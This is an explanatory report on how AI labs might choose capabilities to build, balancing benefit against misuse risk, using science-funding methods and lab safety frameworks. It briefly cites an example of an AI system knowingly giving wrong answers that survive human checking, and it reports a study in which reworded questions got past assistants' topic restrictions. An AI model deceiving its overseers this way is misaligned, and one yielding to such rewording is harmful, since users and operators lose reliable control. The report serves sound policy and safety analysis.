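# How AI labs should choose which capabilities to build, given benefit and misuse risk

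## The choice a lab makes when it decides what to build

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains artificial intelligence systems. It decides which capabilities those systems will have, meaning what they can do, such as designing proteins or finding flaws in software. No lab can pursue every capability at once, because each takes skilled staff and compute (processing time on specialised chips), and both are scarce. In March 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would close Sora, a video-generation app it had launched the previous September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a great deal of compute at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. A week before the announcement, the company's head of applications had told staff that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots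 from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

Choices like this one also affect which dangers a lab creates, because many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Finding such a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder intends to patch it or exploit it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) says developers face a dilemma, because deploying a model with dual-use capabilities invites misuse and withholding it forfeits the benefits.

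Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that people might use an AI system to cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is a different problem, in which the system itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. The paper's example is a system that confidently gives answers that stand up to human checking, although the system knows they are wrong. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more strictly than this report does, to cover only harm that a system causes knowingly. If an AI controller overloads a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, they count that as a mistake rather than misalignment.

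A lab has to decide which capabilities to build, in what order and in what kind of system, when some of them could do great harm. Public and charitable funders of science have faced a similar problem for much longer, and labs may be able to use some of their methods.

### Where the choices fall, and what a lab can undo

Labs make this choice in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that runs from collecting data through two phases of training to assembling a usable product and releasing it. A research agenda comes before all of these stages. Decisions generally get harder to undo as the process continues.

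A lab decides which ideas to test and which teams to staff when it sets its research agenda. Most of the research money goes to this work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The error bars are wide, but each company spent most of the money on other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

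A lab that cancels a project at this stage loses only what it has spent, but it can't take back what others have learned from the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says knowledge could reach rivals when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a method from public information. It also raises the possibility of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough shows the others that the result is possible and they work hard to repeat it. If that is right, abandoning a dangerous line of research after it has succeeded achieves much less than never starting it.

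A lab also decides what goes into the data for pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how much this choice affects what a model can do. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They removed medical material from the training data, tried to leave biology intact, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Removing whole documents helped somewhat, but removing individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, worked far better. An ordinary model could have matched the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with less than a seven-thousandth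 of the compute, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. These models are small and medicine is only a proxy, but the effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

A lab can usually add a capability it left out later with more training, but removing one is harder. Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in a base model, the product of pre-training. Shah and colleagues write that removal "has so far remained elusive". Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that suppress knowledge after training, but a few steps of further training on the right material can bring it back.

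*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", defines it as arriving at a model equivalent to one that never saw the data. By this definition, a model that unlearns unwanted data must also lose any useful skill that the data contributed to. The dependable way to remove a capability is therefore to retrain the model from scratch without the data behind it, which means repeating pre-training, the most compute-intensive phase of building a model.

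Some recent methods use pre-training to make capabilities easier to withhold. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a method that steers what a model learns from dual-use data into separate modules, which the lab can later switch off. One training run therefore yields several versions of a model with different capabilities. The method removed capabilities about as well as data filtering did, and far better when only part of the data was labeled. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression during pre-training, and finds that this makes the missing knowledge substantially harder to restore than filtering alone does. With either method, the lab has to know before pre-training which capabilities it may want to withhold.

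A lab often won't know which abilities its training will produce. After pre-training, it gives the model tasks and rewards good results, or shows it worked examples. The lab picks the tasks, but the resulting abilities can go well beyond them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks; its security skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* likewise explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its security flaws.

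While training its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities. The model is weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so the comparison can't show how much the selective effort achieved. A lab that dislikes the result can return to the saved base model and repeat the training that followed. This costs much less than a new pre-training run, and the model keeps whatever it learned in pre-training.

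Tools are the easiest thing for a lab to take back. A lab can connect a model to web search, databases or programs that run code. With enough of these connections, the model becomes an agent, an AI system that plans and takes many steps on its own using software tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a plugin that links models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. A lab that runs the system on its own computers can disconnect a tool, but outsiders who hold a copy of the model can attach whatever tools they like.

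That makes the form of release the hardest decision to reverse. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview at first to eleven partner organisations and some 40 others that maintain critical software, and since October 2026 it has let security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models. It can tighten or loosen these rules at any time, but nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Capabilities also spread through hosted access, though more slowly, because rivals can train their own models on a system's answers, a practice known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way.

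### Three things people call "narrow"

A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, performs many kinds of task, while a specialised system, or narrow AI, works in one domain. Sources differ on how to tell them apart. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, classify systems by how they are trained. The builder of a task-specific system starts with a task and data that contain the right answers, whereas a general-purpose model learns by filling gaps in a mass of data, with no particular use in view. Bengio and colleagues classify systems by their range of uses. They count AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact. All those jobs lie within biology, so both models are specialised if systems are classified by domain.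 They are biological tools, meaning specialised systems trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and the like. A claim about "general-purpose AI" in one source may therefore cover systems that another source would call narrow.

Using "narrow" for three different ways of building or running a system causes worse confusion. These ways differ in what happens to all the other capabilities.

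A lab can train a system on a single domain. A model trained only on protein data cannot write a fraudulent email, because it never learned language. Such a system is also easier to check. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators know its purpose, can define the inputs it will meet, and can run repeatable tests of its output against known answers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends narrow tools wherever they can do the job and traces much of their safety to "bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs". A narrow system can still do harm within its domain, and a strong one can be difficult to train.

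A lab can also fine-tune a general model, which means training a finished model further on material from one domain. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes as purpose-built for the life sciences, seems to be an example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), the updated version combines the coding and tool-use abilities of the general model GPT-5.5 with greater strength in chemistry and genomics. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own tests is modest: 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% on questions about laboratory protocols. Wang and colleagues hold that a fine-tuned general model is still a general-purpose model for regulatory purposes, and Rosalind supports their view. OpenAI offers it only to organisations that pass a review, so the protection against misuse comes mostly from access controls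 rather than from the model being narrow.

The third practice leaves the model as it is and restricts its use. A clinic might instruct a general model to schedule appointments and refuse everything else. The model still has all its other capabilities, and only the instruction restricts their use. Service providers often restrict models this way to improve reliability and save money, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026).

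*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably models follow such instructions. The researchers wrote rules for 21 single-purpose assistants, ran them on 20 open-weight models, and asked exam questions from unrelated subjects. In English, assistants built on the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of these questions, but only 29% when the questions were reworded to look like part of the assistant's job. For Llama-3.3, the refusal rate fell from 70% to 4%. Reminding the models of their rules helped considerably, and newer models may do better. Still, someone who wants a capability that a lab has restricted this way may only have to rephrase the request, while someone who wants it from a protein model would have to train the model to add it.

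### How a lab resembles a science funder

An AI lab has more good proposals than money, as does a science funder such as a government research agency or a medical charity. Both must choose before they know which proposals will succeed, and most of the benefit or harm from their choices falls on people who had no part in them. Science funders cope by scoring proposals by expected benefit, setting limits on acceptable danger, paying out money in stages, and spreading it over many projects.

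The comparison has limits, most obviously that a lab earns revenue. Sora was unprofitable and used a lot of compute, and OpenAI closed it ahead of a possible stock market listing. Revenue is some evidence of benefit, since customers tend to pay for what is useful to them. But it indicates almost nothing about harm to third parties, so a lab that ranks projects by expected income will tend to underrate the dangers of a dual-use capability.

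Labs also have rivals who may build whatever they decline to build, which makes it harder to estimate how much difference a lab's decision makes. Funders compete for prestige and sometimes for discoveries, but rarely this fast or with this much money at stake.

Probably the most important difference between a lab and a research funder is that a lab can't fully predict what it will get. Research produces surprises too, but a grant to study one enzyme seldom leads to something unrelated to enzymes. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software came from training it to write software. Bengio and colleagues report substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will emerge by 2030, which is one reason companies have adopted safety frameworks that call for testing models for dangerous abilities. A funder's methods assume that the contents of each project are known, but a lab knows less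 about what its projects will produce, especially when they involve general-purpose systems.

### An invented lab with three projects

To see how the methods work, suppose a lab is considering three projects. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The protein model designs proteins. The security tool finds and patches software flaws. The general agent can carry out long tasks in many fields. All amounts are in billions of dollars of social value, which counts gains and losses to everyone, not only to the lab. A catastrophe costs 10,000, or ten trillion dollars, whichever project causes it. The last column gives the probability that a project leads to a catastrophe, whether through misuse or misalignment.

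| Project | Cost | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0002 |
| Security tool | 0.5 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| General agent | 5 | 60 | 0.004 |

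## Weighing benefit against harm with expected-value scores

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, has outside scientists score research proposals. Reviewers used to use five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. NIH has regrouped these into three factors: the importance of the research, the rigour and feasibility of its methods, and whether the team has the expertise and resources for it. Reviewers score the first two factors from 1 to 9 and judge only whether the third is sufficient. They then give the proposal an overall impact score. Edge for Scholars' *Evaluating Applications Under NIH’s Simplified Review Framework for Research Project Grants* (2025) explains that 1 on the scale is exceptional, 5 is average and 9 is poor.

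A lab could use a scale like this to rank its ideas, but not to weigh them against their dangers. A 2 is better than a 4, but not by any known amount, so a lab can't compare the difference with a cost or a risk. The three factors also leave out any harm the results could do. Funders handle that with separate rules, some of which can block a project regardless of its score.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. The applications were hard to tell apart because NIH had eventually funded all 25, and reviewers would probably agree more if some were weak. But a lab choosing among its best few ideas faces the same difficulty.

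Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, compares whole causes before it compares proposals. It asks how much good solving a problem would do (importance), how few resources others already devote to it (neglectedness), and how much progress extra resources would bring (tractability). People who want a number rather than a checklist often write the three as a chain of ratios:

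good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that an extra dollar does. For an AI lab, neglectedness is probably the most useful of the three. A tenth company building coding agents adds little if the other nine would have served the same customers. Building a dangerous capability may likewise add little harm if a rival would have built it too.

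### An extra year of science against an earlier danger

Open Philanthropy also measures benefits in a common unit, the welfare gain from giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Matt Clancy, an economist who ran its innovation policy programme, used this unit in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) to study whether faster science does more good than harm. He starts from the worry that advances in biology will one day let small groups engineer pandemics, and calls the era after that point the "time of perils". Faster science brings better medicine and higher incomes sooner, but also the time of perils.

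Clancy introduces the model with a story about a family. The time of perils will begin on the day a child is born, but the child's parent can delay it by a year by holding science back for a year. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying in each year of peril, and let *U* be the value of a lifetime. A year of science exposes the child to one more year of peril, an expected loss of *dU*. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the total expected loss is 2*dU*. The benefits of science arrive so late that only the grandchild gets them. If higher income raises the value of a lifetime by a proportion *x* and longer life raises it by *y*, the benefit is about (*x* + *y*)*U*. The year of science is worth having if *d* is below (*x* + *y*)/2.

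He puts the income gain from a year of science at about 0.25% in every later year. He counts a healthy year of life as 2 units and adds the logarithm of any rise in income, so the extra income adds 0.0025 to a year worth 2, which makes *x* 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which makes *y* about 0.26%. Half the sum of *x* and *y* is roughly 0.2%, so in this story people should want the extra year of science unless the time of perils raises their yearly chance of dying by more than 0.2 percentage points.

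The full model adds up the welfare of everyone from now on, with and without a one-year pause in science. The time of perils begins after 15 years. The benefits take 74 years to reach the average person, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world. A weapon made in one country could threaten every other country within weeks, so people live with the danger for decades before most of them benefit. The pause lowers growth from technology for one year, from 1% to 0.75%, and delays health progress by about seven months.

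To estimate the danger, Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About 170 people took part. Some were superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting contests, and others were specialists in the risks under discussion. They made forecasts, argued online and revised their answers, typically over dozens of hours. Clancy calculates *d* for each group from the median answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. The experts' figure is 18 times the superforecasters'. Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one extra year like that every 48 years, and the experts' to one every two and a half years.

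| Forecast | Extra yearly risk of death | Return per dollar, simple version | Return per dollar, realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

The returns measure how many times more good a dollar does when spent on science than when given to the person earning $50,000. The simple version gives a much higher return because it lets a small fall in deaths compound into a larger population forever. The realistic version holds births constant and lets the health gains from science shrink over time. Clancy prefers the realistic version and settles on a return of around 60.

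The returns in the two versions differ by a factor of about five, but the break-even risk hardly changes. Science stops being worthwhile when the extra yearly risk of death passes 0.15% in the simple version and 0.13% in the realistic one. Even the lower figure would mean more deaths every year than covid caused in 2021, and it is more than three times the experts' forecast and about 60 times the superforecasters'.

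The estimate of the return has also changed a lot since the first version. *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's online summary of that version, gave a preferred return of 220 and a break-even range of 0.2% to 0.5%. He then added the long delays before new technology reaches the rest of the world, as he explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A lab that estimates a project's benefit should expect its figures to change by about this much. It may do better to calculate how dangerous the project would have to be to stop being worthwhile, and then ask whether anyone thinks the danger is that high.

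### Extinction and the discount rate

All these figures leave out catastrophes that end civilisation, about which the two groups of forecasters disagree far more. Clancy infers that the superforecasters put the yearly chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic during the time of perils at 0.00016%, and that the biosecurity experts put it at 0.02286%, about 140 times as high.

To include extinction, he subtracts very nearly the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the long-run future. He doesn't estimate that value, but asks how large it would have to be to make the pause worthwhile. In the realistic version, with the superforecasters' numbers, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the world's present welfare, or everyone's wellbeing for 11 days. Dividing this by the chance of extinction, 0.00016%, gives about 19,000 years. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters'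 numbers should want the pause only if the long-run future is worth more than 19,000 years of life as it is now. On the experts' numbers, the threshold is 95 years. Many people would accept that the future is worth more than 95 years but hesitate to say it is worth more than 19,000, so whether they favor the pause can depend on which forecasters they trust.

The result also depends on how much weight the distant future gets. Clancy discounts later benefits by 2% a year because he estimates a 2% yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends can no longer predict what a policy will do, not because he thinks people born later matter less. That 2% consists of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for a break in economic growth, and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI.

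Readers of the online summary objected to this discounting. One wrote that even a 1% rate, applied for 10,000 years, absurdly implies that our distant ancestors should have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for present civilisation never existing. Another pointed out that people are hardly more ignorant about what happens in 1,000,010 years than in 1,000,000, so the discount shouldn't keep compounding. One suggestion was a rate that falls over time, from 1% for the next few years to 0.01% thousands of years ahead. A reader replied to the ancestor example that our ancestors never faced such a choice and couldn't have known if they had.

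Clancy answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that extinction is an exception. Nobody can predict what a science policy will do in a billion years, but if humanity dies out, it will certainly still be extinct then, so his extinction calculation leaves the value of the future open. The readers' objection is therefore stronger against the return of 60 than against the thresholds of 95 and 19,000 years. A 2% rate also implies that the world changes beyond recognition every 50 years. Clancy agrees that this has not been true historically, but he chose the rate because he expects the future to be stranger than the past.

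Clancy does use discounting, though, to judge whether 19,000 years is a plausible value. He calculates that a future much like the present would be worth that much only at a discount rate of about 0.05%, well below the rates economists normally use. One critic replied that if people settle space, a few decades of a vastly larger population would pass the threshold. Clancy similarly notes that a one-in-a-trillion chance of colonising the galaxy could be worth at least a million years of present welfare.

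He leans towards the superforecasters, and puts the chance that they're right at about three in four. In the tournament, the people who best predicted what others would say tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. The people most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which suggests that some of them are just pessimistic. These reasons are sensible, but weak grounds for settling a 140-fold disagreement. After allowing for the possibilities that the danger will come even without faster science and that faster science will help to end it, he estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

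Clancy does not multiply the 6% by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That is sensible advice for someone improving peer review, which has only a remote link to any particular weapon, but it is harder for an AI lab to follow when the benefit and the danger come from the same system. Clancy allows for exceptions where the risks are unusually obvious, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous, and a capable general agent seems closer to that case than to peer review.

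### Scoring the three projects

A lab can do the same kind of calculation for a single project. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the only bad outcome that matters is a catastrophe, the score is:

score = benefit − cost − (probability of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe)

The table below shows the scores for the invented lab's three projects, in billions of dollars of social value, assuming a catastrophe costs 10,000. The last two columns show the scores if the true probability of catastrophe is a quarter of the lab's estimate, or five times that estimate.

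| Project | Expected loss | Score | Score per dollar of cost | Score at a quarter of the probability | Score at five times the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 2 | 2.8 | 14 | 4.3 | −5.2 |
| Security tool | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 6.75 | −7.5 |
| General agent | 40 | 15 | 3 | 45 | −145 |

By the lab's own estimates, every project is worth doing. The general agent has the highest score but the lowest score per dollar, so the ranking depends on whether the lab is short of money or good ideas.

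Varying the probabilities from a quarter of the estimates to five times the estimates changes the sign of every score. That 20-fold range is about as wide as the gap between the superforecasters and the biosecurity experts on yearly deaths, and both groups had spent weeks on the subject. The agent's score is the most fragile, reaching zero when the probability is only 1.4 times the estimate, compared with 2.4 times for the protein model and 2.5 times for the security tool. Costs, which a lab knows best, affect the scores least. If every project cost twice as much, the scores would still be 2.6, 4 and 10.

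Expected value depends on the average of the probabilities the lab considers possible. This average can be well above the lab's middle estimate, because high possibilities raise it more than low ones reduce it. Suppose the lab thinks the true probability is equally likely to be a quarter of its estimate, the estimate itself, or five times the estimate. The average is then about 2.1 times the estimate. Using this average lowers the protein model's score to 0.6, the security tool's to 1.25, and the agent's to −28. Accounting for uncertainty reverses the decision on the agent, even though the lab has learned nothing new about it.

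Experience won't quickly correct the estimate either. If the agent's probability of catastrophe really is 0.004, then on average 249 out of 250 such projects will end without one. Suppose a lab builds 20 similar agents and none causes a catastrophe. That record would be 98% likely if the true probability were 0.001, and still 67% likely if it were 0.02. The lab's track record therefore provides the least evidence about the term that most affects the agent's score.

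The size of the loss causes a similar problem. The agent's score turns negative if the loss from a catastrophe is set at 13,750 instead of 10,000. Someone who counts all future generations could defend a figure thousands of times larger, which would make the benefits of proteins or safer software hardly matter. The lab would then reject any project with a conceivable path to extinction and approve almost anything that might make extinction slightly less likely. Few people would run a lab this way, and I think they'd be right not to, because its decisions would depend on the numbers they know least about.

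### What estimates exist for AI

One starting point is a Delphi study run in late 2025 and reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For each, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

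The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, it still put all 24 risks above 5% and five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

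These numbers are very high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The panel's answers don't imply quite that figure, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

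A lab can't use these figures directly in its formula, because they cover the whole industry and the lab needs the probability that its own project adds. The study's threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is also only a hundredth of the loss in the running example. To get from 21.5% to something like the agent's 0.004, the lab would have to guess how many of these catastrophes would be as large as the one in the example, and how much its agent raises their probability. The study is stronger evidence for including the risk term in the score than for any particular value of it.

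Benefits are hard to estimate too. Labs publish test results, such as OpenAI's figures for GPT-Rosalind in chemistry and genomics, but these measure skill, and to use the formula a lab has to estimate value to the world. Clancy needed a long chain of evidence to connect research with welfare. For instance, he estimated how much technology depends on science using a 1994 survey, in which corporate research managers said that about 20% of their projects relied on public research, and a count showing that 26% of US patents in 2018 cited a scientific article. For the protein model, a lab would need to know how many drug projects use its designs, how many of those would have failed without them, and how long the resulting drugs take to reach patients.

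General-purpose systems make it easy to skip this work, because a small percentage improvement across a huge area is still a huge benefit. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an example with made-up numbers. If a billion dollars a year made the world's $360 billion of science spending 10% more effective, and each dollar of science yields $70 of value, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year. A lab could do the same calculation for an agent that speeds up all research by 10%. The result would look impressive, but it would depend almost entirely on the assumed 10%.

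### Why the winning score is probably too high

Even if a lab's estimates are right on average, the project with the highest estimate will tend to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, and with ten projects it will average about 1.5. A lab that picks the highest estimate is picking the project with the most favorable error and counting that error as expected benefit.

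This problem is worse for dangerous projects. A project can reach the top of the list because it is good or because the lab has underestimated the chance of catastrophe, and the lab can't tell which from the score.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar projects have usually achieved, and to pull the noisier estimates harder. If the true values of such projects have an average *m* and a standard deviation *τ*, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation *σ*, and both follow a bell curve, then:

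adjusted estimate = *m* + [*τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (estimate − *m*)

Suppose the invented lab's earlier projects returned 6 per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The protein model's estimate is 14, but the lab has never built one, so the estimate's error might have a standard deviation of 8. The fraction in brackets is then 16/80, or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 7.6. The lab knows software better, so the error in the security tool's estimate of 9 might have a standard deviation of only 3. Its fraction is 16/25, or 0.64, and its adjusted estimate is 7.9, which now puts it slightly above the protein model.

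The formula can mislead when a project is very unlike the lab's previous work, as the general agent is. The agent's estimate is 3, with an error of 12, and the formula raises it to 5.7. Almost all of the adjusted score comes from the average of the lab's earlier projects, which were smaller and safer and never caused a catastrophe. That average is a poor guide to the agent, and relying on it makes the agent look safer the less the lab knows about it. The errors in the agent's score also don't follow a bell curve, because a mistake about the chance of catastrophe can lose far more than it can gain.

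## Risk limits that can overrule a high score

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Its reviewers had scored the science, which was good, but they didn't have to decide whether anyone should make such a virus.

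US funders later added a separate risk review, in which different people examine a proposal after it has been scored for merit. A virologist can judge whether an experiment will work, but may know little about how often laboratories have accidents or what a terrorist could do with a published method. Virologists also tend to favor research in their own field. And if risk were averaged into the merit score, high marks for importance could offset it. This would be common in pandemic research, because the viruses most worth understanding are often the ones most likely to kill people.

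### The American rules on dangerous biology

Laboratory safety lapses in 2014 turned the debate over the ferret experiments into policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

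During the pause NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon published its report in 2016. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor to show how likely an outbreak was, so Gryphon compared each modified virus with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. Many modifications added little risk by this measure, but a few added a lot, such as making a coronavirus spread more easily. Gryphon put numbers on much of the risk but described the benefits in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of experiments needed extra review, and that some experiments shouldn't go ahead.

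The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent, and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A panel drawn from several disciplines reviewed proposals that had already passed merit review. It applied eight criteria, which in shortened form are:

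1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No safer method would answer the question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond to accidents.
6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows continued oversight.
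8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Benefit is part of the third criterion, but a project had to meet all eight, so even a very valuable vaccine couldn't make up for a careless laboratory or for ignoring a safer method.

The panel could find a project acceptable, acceptable if the researchers changed some experiments or added safeguards, or unacceptable. The second outcome lets a funder keep most of a project's benefit while removing the part that makes it dangerous.

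The framework's weak point was the referral of projects to the panel, because a strict limit does little good if few projects reach the people who apply it. Funding staff had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, and they referred only a handful. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had never set a standard for what the phrase meant.

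The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. It put research whose results others could misuse in one category and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in another. The second category got a further review at department level. Researchers had to flag their own work first, and their institutions then had to check it. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design such a pathogen.

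On May 5, 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It ended such funding in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and allowed agencies to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new one. For research that met the order's definition, the suspension left refusal as the only available outcome.

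### The limits that AI companies set themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published safety policies. These policies generally set limits on capability rather than on the probability of harm, because a lab can test whether a model is able to do something dangerous but not how likely someone is to use it that way. The three frameworks below are the current ones from the largest American labs.

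| Company | What triggers a limit | Who decides | Does benefit count? | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, on advice from an internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing them | Not among the listed grounds | High: before release. Critical: during development as well |
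| Anthropic | Capability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to commit sabotage, or to automate research | The company, with some outside review of its risk reports | Yes | Risk reports cover both training and release |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower warning levels for some | Internal governance bodies | In part | Misuse safeguards: before outside release. Protection against theft: during development |

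OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a limit in the funders' sense. In biology, a model is High if it gives real help to a novice trying to make a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It committed to halting further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. To judge whether safeguards are good enough, its safety group considers the capability, the threat, the safeguards and what other companies have already released, but not how useful the model is.

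OpenAI may make an exception and relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must publicly acknowledge doing so, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves more room for judgment. It treats a lack of safeguards on rival models as a reason to accept more risk in releasing the company's own, because the release then adds less danger. It also lets the company decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

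Anthropic used to have something closer to a fixed limit, a commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with one list of safeguards the company plans to put in place regardless of what others do, and another of stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now publishes risk reports in which it explains whether the benefits of training or releasing a model justify the risk. This is close to the expected-value approach, but without a formula.

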